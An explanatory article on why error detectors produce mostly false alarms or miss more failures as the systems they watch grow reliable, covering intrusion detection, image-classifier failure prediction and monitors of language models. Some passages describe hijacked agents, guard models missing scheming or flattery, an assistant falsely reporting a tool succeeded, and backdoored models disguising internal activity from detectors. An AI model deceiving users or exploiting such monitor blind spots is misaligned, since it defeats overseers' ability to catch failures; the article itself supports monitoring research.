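# Error detectors that degrade as the system they monitor becomes more reliable

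## How error detectors are scored and why rare errors trouble them

An error detector inspects a system's work and flags whatever looks wrong. It may be a program that watches network traffic, a language model that grades another model's answers or its own, or a person at an airport X-ray screen. Improving the monitored system while leaving the detector unchanged often makes the pair safer, but it can also make the detector less useful. Its alarms may become mostly false, or it may miss most of the few failures that remain. Sometimes nobody can collect enough failures to find out whether it works at all.

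Language models that help write scientific papers sometimes invent references that look genuine. According to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), the company GPTZero found such references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and conferences now run automatic checkers on submissions. In this example, the monitored system is whatever produced the reference list, and the detector is the checker. A failure is an invented or garbled reference, and a sound case is a genuine one.

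The *failure rate*, written π, is the share of all references that are failures; statisticians also call it the base rate or prevalence. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of failures that the checker flags, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), however, studied models that grade answers to reasoning problems and counted a correct answer as the positive case, so it reports the catch rate as the "true negative rate". The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of genuine references that the checker wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged references that really are failures. The catch rate describes only failures and the false-alarm rate only genuine references, but precision describes a mix of the two, so it also depends on how common failures are.

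### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a detector when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of references are invented. A checker that never flags anything is 99% accurate but catches none of the inventions. A checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine references is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 97.9%.

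*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the catch rate with the share of sound cases that the detector passes, (c + 1 − f)/2. The idle checker now scores 50%, the same as random guessing, and the useful one scores 94%. Zhou and colleagues report this score because their test sets hold unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Both scores depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and flag the cases above the threshold, so lowering it raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. *Discriminative power* means how well the suspicion scores separate failures from sound cases, regardless of the threshold or how rare failures are. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots catch rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly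 chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

AUROC compares one failure with one sound case at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as one minus the average false-alarm rate over thresholds set at the failures' scores, an expression that does not contain π. This makes AUROC good for comparing detectors tested on different data, but we can infer little from a high AUROC about how useful the alarms will be in practice.

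### Precision as failures become rarer

The formula for precision follows from counting. Take N cases. Of these, πN are failures, and the detector flags πcN of them. The other (1 − π)N cases are sound, and the detector flags (1 − π)fN of those by mistake. Dividing the real failures in the flagged pile by the whole pile, N cancels:

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Now hold the detector fixed at a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which most people would call good, and let the monitored system improve. Out of 100,000 cases:

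| Failure rate π | Failures | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes as the monitored system improves, because nearly all cases are sound from the start. The reviewers' workload therefore levels off at about 1,000 flags, while the number of real failures among them keeps falling. To keep at least half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate must stay below roughly πc, the failure rate times the share of failures the detector catches. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate thus requires a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate to keep the same share of alarms real.

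Real detectors often perform much worse than the one in the table. On the main public test set of Kim and colleagues, where about 54% of the references are bad, the language model GPT-5.1 flags 84% of the bad references and 41% of the genuine ones, giving a precision of about 71%. At a failure rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference, the same two rates give a precision of 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the independent tools at that failure rate, about 16%, because it flags only 5% of genuine references, but it misses more than half of the bad ones.

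Even a detector with a good AUROC can raise mostly false alerts when errors are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for AI agents, which are language models that operate tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, and the detectors look for traces of this in the record of the agent's actions. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879. At its working threshold it flags 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of the rest, so if 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises about twelve false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At the same 2% rate, it is 11.7% if they are all ordinary and 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. In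 the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Even when errors are only moderately rare, a detector needs a low false-alarm rate to be precise. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as predictive monitors, assumes a failure rate of 8% and requires a catch rate of at least 75% with a precision of at least 70%. By the formula, a monitor that catches exactly 75% of failures must keep its false-alarm rate below about 2.8%. No model tested met both conditions. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a case from 2017, when police cameras scanned about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff. The face-recognition software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of the flags were wrong, so its precision was 7% even though its false-alarm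 rate was only about 1.4%.

Researchers disagree about which summary score, if any, should replace AUROC here. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against catch rate. In their small example, a classifier has the same accuracy, catch rate and false-alarm rate on two sets of twenty cases, but its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when the number of positive cases falls from ten to five. McDermott and colleagues dispute the common belief that the area under such a plot is always the better score for rare events. They prove that it gives extra weight to ranking mistakes among the highest-scored cases, which suits some uses and not others, and rarity alone does not determine which. *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong about classifiers for misaligned AI behaviour, recommends reporting the catch rate at false-alarm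 rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. This seems the most useful of the three for rare failures, since much of the area AUROC measures lies at false-alarm rates too high for any reviewing team to tolerate.

### Four causes

The table assumes that only the failure rate changes. When a real system improves, other things may change too, and it is useful to distinguish four causes of a detector's decline.

The table shows the *base-rate effect*, in which precision falls because failures become rarer. The detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, so its discriminative power is unchanged. The classic example is Stefan Axelsson's calculation for computer intrusions, discussed in the next section.

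*Harder remaining errors* lower the catch rate itself. Improvements tend to remove the crude failures, and those that remain look more like sound work. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) showed a general version of this in medicine, in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, which the test measures with some error. When they shifted the whole population towards health, the disease became rarer and sensitivity fell, because a larger share of the remaining patients sat just past the cut-off, where a small error is enough to miss them. Language-model verifiers, which a later section covers, show much larger drops. One that Zhou and colleagues tested rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers and 17% of a stronger one's. In such a case the detector's measured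 catch rate falls, and its measured AUROC usually will too, although the detector is unchanged. Conversely, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a change that makes an image classifier worse may add failures that are easy to spot, and so make the detector look better.

These two causes affect the scores differently. In the table, precision falls from 48% to 8% when the failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%. If the catch rate also drops from 90% to 50%, precision falls only a little further, to about 5%, but misses rise from 10 to 50. Someone who watches only precision would barely notice the drop in catch rate.

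A *lack of failure examples* can weaken a detector that learns from labelled data. If one training example in a thousand is a failure, a detector that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Training that rewards average correctness therefore pushes the detector towards approving everything, and it may become worse at telling failures from correct outputs. This happens only when the detector is trained or retrained on the improved system's output, so it does not affect fixed rules or detectors whose training ended before the system improved.

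*Lack of test cases* makes a detector's performance harder to measure, even if the detector still distinguishes failures from correct outputs as well as before. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a test run of 1,000 cases contains one failure on average, and a catch rate measured on one failure can only be 0% or 100%. Failures found in other ways may not be a good substitute. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines monitors that AI companies run over the records of their own agents' work. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every record that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI responds that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases, which any monitor would presumably find.

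### The undetected-failure rate

Even if detectors get worse as failures become rarer, this may matter less because there are fewer failures to miss. A checker that misses half of the invented references does little damage when only one reference in ten thousand is invented. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* lends this some support, explaining that as a condition becomes rarer, a positive test result deserves less trust but a negative one deserves more. In the table above, about 1.1% of the unflagged cases in the top row are failures, compared with 0.001% in the bottom row.

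The quantity that tests the objection is the *undetected-failure rate*, the share of all cases that fail and also get past the detector:

undetected-failure rate = π(1 − c)

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) define the same quantity for classifiers that can decline to answer and call it "generalized risk". They reason that a designer can prevent silent failures either by making the system fail less or by catching more of the failures that remain, and that a score such as AUROC measures only the second. Jaeger and colleagues had earlier called preventing and detecting failures "two sides of the same coin".

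The undetected-failure rate can fall while the catch rate falls. Say a system fails in 10% of cases and its detector catches 90% of them; 1% of all cases slip through. The system improves until it fails in 1% of cases, and the detector gets much worse and catches only half. Now 0.5% slip through. Traub and colleagues also average the rate over all thresholds, which gives a formula in the system's accuracy *a* and the detector's AUROC:

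average undetected-failure rate = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This measure is 1.4% for a system with 90% accuracy and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9. It is 0.3% for a system with 99% accuracy and a detector with an AUROC of 0.7. The second pair is safer by this measure, even though its detector is weaker.

So the objection is often right, except in some cases where the detector is very good to begin with. If a detector catches 99% of failures and the failure rate is 10%, undetected failures make up 0.1% of cases. If the failure rate then falls to 1% and the catch rate to 80%, they make up 0.2%, twice as many as before. Fewer failures go undetected as long as the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate, 1 − c, rises. The miss rate can rise at most tenfold for a detector that already misses one failure in ten, but up to a hundredfold for one that misses one in a hundred.

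The undetected-failure rate also has limits. It gives a misspelt author's name the same weight as a deleted database, so it can fall while the harm grows if the remaining undetected failures are the serious ones. It also doesn't account for the amount of work a system does. If a system fails a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much work, ten times as many failures will go undetected at the same catch rate.

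It also requires someone to know c, which can't be measured well without enough test cases. If c is unknown, the only safe assumption is that the detector catches nothing, which puts the undetected-failure rate at π. But many organisations learn their failure rate mainly from what the detector flags. After removing the false alarms, they observe πc, and they can't tell from a fall in that number whether the system is failing less often or the detector is missing more failures.

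## Intrusion detection, where rare attacks make most alarms false

An intrusion detection system monitors activity on a computer network and alerts a security officer when something looks like an attack. The failures here are intrusions, which are rare among the mostly harmless activity in the logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how few false alarms such a system must raise for an officer to take its alarms seriously. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test result.

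### How few false alarms the officer needs

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day of what users and programs do. Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, used the higher figure, and estimated from an earlier study of system logs that each would affect about ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a failure rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records into events of ten leaves the rate unchanged, with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

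The precision formula then gives:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

For most alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must stay below 2 in 100,000 even if the detector catches every intrusion, and below 1.4 in 100,000 if it catches 70%. Axelsson set the target at 1 in 100,000 with a catch rate of 70%. Cutting false alarms improves precision much more than raising the catch rate does. A detector that catches half of the intrusions at the target false-alarm rate has a precision of 50%, far higher than that of a detector that catches all of them but raises ten times as many false alarms.

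The requirement that half of the alarms be real is the weakest part of the argument. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security officers and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people would already have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. One could object that a single false alarm a day takes little time to check, whatever share of the alarms is real. Axelsson believed that the officer would still learn to ignore all alarms, which is plausible, but the paper has no data on it. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, the conclusion hardly depends on how many false alarms an officer will tolerate.

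Precision depends more on what counts as one case. Axelsson assumes that an intrusion affects a single event, but acknowledges that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect many more. If each intrusion affected 20 events, the failure rate would be 40 in 100,000. A detector with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a precision of 22%, compared with 1.4% at one event per intrusion.

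Axelsson also compared the target with three published studies of real detectors. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between about one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. But the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the target, as did two methods that learned patterns in programs' requests to the operating system. Axelsson concluded that proving detectors could not meet the target would take as much further work as proving they could.

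### Learning what normal activity looks like

Most of the DARPA entrants' kind of detector, the *signature* detector, looks for patterns of attack that somebody has already described. An *anomaly* detector instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Its builders start by collecting a stretch of activity that they believe is harmless. They describe each case with a few numbers, such as the hours a user was logged on and the megabytes the user sent, and fit a model of how those numbers usually vary. Each new case then gets a score for how far it departs from the model. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, defined by

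D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of numbers for the new case and μ is their average over normal activity. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which of them rise and fall together. Someone who logs on for one hour but sends as much data as in a typical ten-hour day gets a high score, even if neither number is unusual by itself.

The builders set the threshold using normal cases that they kept out of training. If they can accept false alarms on 1% of normal cases, they set the threshold at the score that 1% of these held-out cases exceed.

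This method requires no examples of failures, which makes it attractive when failures are rare and normal activity is plentiful. But the threshold sets only the false-alarm rate. The catch rate depends on how unusual the failures look, which the builders can't measure without some failures to test on. The base-rate effect also still applies. At Axelsson's site, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms a day.

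Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). An anomaly detector finds unusual activity, but the security officer wants to find harmful activity. Ordinary network traffic varies enormously, so a new application or a misconfigured machine can look strange, while an intruder with a stolen password may look like any other employee. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding activity unlike any of them. They recommended designing a detector for a narrow, well-understood threat.

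Normal activity also changes. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the detector from the previous section, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, has a precision of 8%. Suppose the company installs new backup software that soon produces 5% of all harmless events, and the detector flags half of them. The overall false-alarm rate rises to about 3.5% and precision falls to 2.5%, although the attacks haven't changed. Retraining on recent activity would fix this, but Axelsson mentions that an attacker can then gradually train the detector to treat the attack as normal.

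Tests can easily miss this problem. In the DARPA evaluation, detectors caught a much smaller share of attacks that were not in their training data, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic.

### Anomaly detectors for language models

Researchers now apply the same idea to AI systems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether "guard models", which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, could recognise seven kinds of misbehaviour deliberately left out of their training data, including scheming and extreme flattery. With thresholds that allowed few false alarms on ordinary safe conversations, the guards caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding two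 anomaly scores, one of them the Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a guard model 20 times the size.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows that Sommer and Paxson's objection still applies. In the training data, the assistant's software tools always work. In a test conversation, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The guard model passes the conversation, but the anomaly detector flags it because the training data contains no tool errors. The detector is reacting to the error, not the lie, so it would presumably also flag an assistant that reported the same error honestly. Feng and colleagues accept that unusual conversations are often harmless, and they include a set of safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure false alarms of this kind. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training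 data as they turn up. This should work as long as whoever sorts the anomalies rarely mistakes a failure for a harmless one.

The higher catch rate also barely improves precision. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of safe conversations and one conversation in 1,000 is a failure, increasing the catch rate from 39% to 45% raises precision from 3.8% to 4.3%. The extra catches are still worth having, but about 96% of the conversations sent to reviewers would be false alarms either way.

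*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates for a detector trained only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. On two collections of offensive and hateful posts, with thresholds set to catch 95% of the harmful text, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts, whereas the best competing tools flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. Even so, if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 2.0% would mean 21 false alarms for each real one. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants and the harmful text from social media, so the detector could have separated them partly by style. However, the paper also reports 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on a set of prompts meant to provoke such refusals.

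Other researchers look for anomalies inside the model instead of in its text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity on easy questions with the normal names, then tested whether the detectors could spot the faulty rule on hard questions. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. But for the more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the model had learned the faulty rule on both. Detection was better overall on the weaker model, Mistral 7B, but Johnston and colleagues note that two models are too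 few to establish a trend.

They also found that some of the success in an earlier version of the task was probably spurious. That version used one name for each kind of behaviour, so a detector could do well just by noticing an unfamiliar name. With 16 names for each, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except one. A model could also hide unusual internal activity from detectors that rely on it, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which instead measures how well a set of trusted examples can explain each output. This method beat earlier ones at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour), including in language models trained to disguise them.

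### Which score to trust when failures are rare

Many of these studies report AUROC, which can be high even for a detector that would be nearly useless at Axelsson's site. Suppose an officer there ranks a day's 100,000 events by suspicion score and reads from the top. An AUROC of 0.99 means that a harmless event outscores an intrusion only 1% of the time. But almost all the events are harmless, so on average about 1,000 of them rank above each intrusion.

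That average can also hide very different rankings. Suppose detector A ranks both of the day's intrusions just below 1,000 harmless events, while detector B ranks one intrusion first and the other below 2,000 harmless events. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but the officer finds an intrusion only after 1,000 false alarms with detector A and at the first alarm with detector B.

A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against catch rate, shows the difference. The area under it is roughly the average of the precision at each point where the officer reaches a failure. This is (1/1,001 + 2/1,002)/2, or about 0.15%, for detector A and (1/1 + 2/2,002)/2, or about 50%, for detector B.

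Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, recommended precision-recall curves for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. They also proved that, on a given dataset, one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is also never below the other's. Two detectors can therefore rank differently on the two plots only if their curves cross, as they do for A and B. In an example from the paper with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, the detector with the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.813) has the smaller area under its precision-recall curve (0.038 against 0.514).

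Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal with real software. They tested five programs that search for the genes of small regulatory molecules called microRNAs, using 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Both areas are far below the AUROCs but well above the 0.008 or so expected from random guessing, whose precision equals the share of positive cases. Because precision-recall area changes with the mix of positive and negative cases in the test set, areas from different datasets are hard to compare.

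McDermott and colleagues base their objection to preferring precision-recall area for all rare events on this formula:

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (f / share of all cases flagged)

where the average runs over thresholds set at the failures' scores. Near the top of the ranking the detector has flagged very few cases, and dividing by that small share produces the extra weight on high-scored mistakes. AUROC rises by the same amount whichever pair of neighbouring cases in the wrong order someone corrects. They therefore recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main worry, as in early cancer screening, and precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

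The two detectors above support their point. An officer who can check only ten events a day should choose B. But a site that must find both intrusions and can check 1,002 events should choose A, because B would require checking 2,002. B has a much larger precision-recall area in both situations, and intrusions are equally rare in both.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that precision-recall area can favour groups where positive cases are more common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, and choosing changes by precision-recall area worsened the ranking within the 1% group. This suggests that error detectors selected by this measure could neglect the parts of a system where failures have already become rare.

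Part of the dispute comes from careless citation. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The most common source for the claim was Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the curve is more informative but not that its area is the better score for choosing between models. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems. Neither area is enough for Axelsson's officer, who fears missed intrusions and has little time. The officer needs to know what share of intrusions the detector catches when it raises only as many alarms as one person can check, calculated for the failure rate at that site.

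### What happens as the logs grow

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. On an average day, a detector that meets the original target catches 1.4 of the two intrusions and raises one false alarm, a precision of 58%. If harmless activity grows tenfold and intrusions stay at two a day, there are ten false alarms and precision falls to 12%. After another tenfold increase, there are 100 false alarms and precision is 1.4%.

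As long as the new activity resembles the old, the detector's catch rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same. It still catches 1.4 intrusions a day, and the intrusions are no harder to recognise. But the officer now has to check about 70 false alarms for each real one.

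## Image classifiers that leave few mistakes to learn from

The detectors in the last section could stay the same while the activity around them grew, because intruders come from outside a network. An image classifier's failures are its own wrong labels. *Failure prediction* means judging whether each label is likely to be wrong, so that a car can rely on its other sensors or a hospital can pass a scan to a doctor. Many failure predictors learn from the classifier's past errors, so an accurate classifier gives them few examples.

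The simplest failure predictor needs no errors to learn from. A classifier typically gives every class a probability and answers with the most probable one. The probability of that class, the *top probability*, can serve as a confidence score, and the lower it is, the more suspect the answer.

### Predicting the probability of the right answer

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) points out that this score, the top probability, tends to be high even for wrong answers because it is by definition the largest of the class probabilities. Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees a picture of a cat and gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 20%. Its top probability is 70%, the same as for a picture of a dog that it correctly classifies with 70%. The *true class probability*, the probability given to the correct class, separates the two pictures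 because it is 20% for the cat and 70% for the dog.

If the true class probability is above 1/2, no other class can be higher, so the answer must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be higher, so the answer must be wrong. Between these limits the answer could be either, although Corbière and colleagues saw very little overlap in practice. Some of this neat separation comes from using the correct label, which nobody has for a new picture. They therefore built a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true class probability from the picture:

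1. They train the classifier in the usual way and then freeze it.
2. For each training picture, they record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
3. They attach five new layers to the classifier's last layer but one. These layers output a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the recorded probability.
4. They copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to improve the estimate. The original layers still produce the labels, so the labels do not change.

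The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class. MNIST and SVHN contain digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel.

| Images | Top probability | ConfidNet, trained on the classifier's training images | ConfidNet, trained on held-out images |
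|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

ConfidNet detected errors better than the classifier's top probability on every dataset, but by a wide margin only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.921, against 0.915 for the top probability. Areas under the precision-recall curve are higher on CIFAR-100 than on the other datasets, partly because that classifier mislabels about a third of new images, and high precision is easier to achieve when errors are common.

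A classifier that has nearly memorised its training pictures makes few mistakes on them, and those few may not resemble its mistakes on new pictures. On CIFAR-100, the classifier labelled 95.6% of its training pictures correctly but only 66.0% of held-out ones. Corbière and colleagues therefore also trained a version of ConfidNet on a tenth of the pictures, which they kept out of the classifier's training. The last column shows the results. On MNIST and SVHN, this version did worse than the top probability, which requires no training.

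Holding pictures out of training doesn't help much when the classifier is also accurate on new ones. A held-out tenth yields more errors than the rest only if the classifier errs more than nine times as often on new pictures as on those it trained on. On CIFAR-100 it errs about eight times as often, so 5,000 held-out pictures yield about 1,700 errors and the other 45,000 about 2,000. With similar numbers of errors, the held-out ones worked slightly better for training the detector, presumably because they were more typical. A larger held-out set would provide more errors but leave fewer pictures for training the classifier.

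ConfidNet's training target also makes better use of scarce errors. A detector trained only on "right" and "wrong" labels gets the same label for every correct answer, whereas the true class probability distinguishes a correct answer at 55% from one at 99%. Corbière and colleagues found that training on this probability instead of right/wrong labels raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 48.0% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 50.5% on CamVid. The advantage should shrink as the classifier's true class probabilities approach 100% on nearly all its training images, because the target then hardly varies.

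### Giving errors more weight

In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) tried such detectors on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their more accurate classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), labels 83.9% of new photographs correctly. They trained a copy of it to detect its errors. The detector caught 0.02% of the errors when trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for right-or-wrong labels, and none when trained with ConfidNet's target.

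A catch rate near zero may only mean that the threshold is badly set. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet also caught no errors at the threshold Luo and colleagues used, 1/K, but its AUROC was 0.92, so a different threshold would have made it useful. On ImageNet, the AUROC was only 0.52 with cross-entropy and 0.60 with ConfidNet's target. These detectors hardly ranked errors better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't have made them useful. Luo and colleagues blame both the scarcity of errors and the difficulty of telling errors from correct answers on such varied photographs. Short training may also have contributed, since each detector made only one pass through the training photographs.

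An obvious remedy is to make each error count for more in training. Luo and colleagues tried several weights with cross-entropy:

| Weight of each error | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 3% | 2% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 56% | 54% | 0.51 |
| 15 | 95% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.52 |

The detector went from approving everything to flagging everything without getting better at telling errors from correct predictions. But a more elaborate weighting scheme from research on rare classes raised the AUROC to 0.66 with cross-entropy and to 0.70 with a loss that gives more weight to hard examples.

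Luo and colleagues' own remedy, the *steep slope loss*, did better still. Let z be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it approves an answer, and let s = z/(1 + |z|), which always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺) if the answer is right

exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻) if the answer is wrong

where α⁺ and α⁻ set how steeply the loss rises as the score moves in the wrong direction. (The paper prints the signs of s the other way round, but its description requires these.) For the ViT they chose α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 3. Flagging a right answer then costs at most about 2.4, while approving a wrong one can cost about 20. Cross-entropy has no such upper limit, so a few extreme cases can have much more influence on it.

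With this loss, the detector caught 38% of the ViT's errors and wrongly flagged 12% of its correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.74. Its precision was about 37%, compared with 16% for flagging answers at random. This is a large improvement, but about 10% of all answers were still wrong and unflagged. The ImageNet results don't compare the detector with the top probability, so they don't show whether training a detector was worthwhile.

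A detector that has learned to approve everything is most dangerous when conditions change. Luo and colleagues altered the style of the test photographs so much that the ViT classified only 16% of them correctly, yet the cross-entropy detector still approved nearly every answer. The steep slope detector caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 56% of the correct answers.

### Calibration and flat minima

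Another approach is to *calibrate* the classifier, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a calibrated classifier gives with 80% confidence are correct. However, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that popular calibration methods often make errors harder to detect.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, but predicting failures requires it to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A classifier that is right 94% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 94% is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Many calibration methods lower confidence on all answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, this erases information about which pictures are hard and makes the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap more.

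One such method, mixup, trains the classifier on blends of two pictures and their labels. With a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.7% but lowered the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.862. By the formula in the first section, the average undetected-failure rate rose from 0.69% to 0.83%, so the classifier and detector together became less safe.

Methods for spotting unfamiliar pictures, which are similar to the anomaly detectors in the last section, also did worse than the top probability. One of them, ODIN, had an AUROC of 0.795 on the same network. These methods are designed to detect pictures far from every known class, but many errors occur on pictures that fall between two known classes.

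Zhu and colleagues also saw the problem develop within a single training run. Late in training, ResNet110's accuracy on new images kept rising while the AUROC of its top probability fell. Stopping early would preserve the higher AUROC but leave the network considerably less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to look for *flat minima*. Training adjusts a network's weights to reach a low value of the loss, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They reasoned that a correct answer that survives such changes must have a comfortable margin over the other classes, so the gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers should be wider. They combined two existing techniques. One averages the weights from several points in training. The other finds, at each step, the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, and trains the network to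 keep the loss low even after that change.

The combination raised ResNet110's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy almost unchanged, and from 0.849 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy also rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. The late decline in AUROC largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from how the network was trained and was not an unavoidable result of having fewer errors. The method also needs no examples of errors, so a shortage of them doesn't hinder it. However, it changes how the classifier learns, so people who have only a finished model can't use it.

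### Comparing detectors across classifiers

Zhu and colleagues also compared their flat-minima method with ConfidNet on another network, VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.936 for their method and 0.921 for ConfidNet. But retraining changes which pictures the classifier gets wrong, so the two detectors had different errors to detect, and comparing their AUROCs can be misleading.

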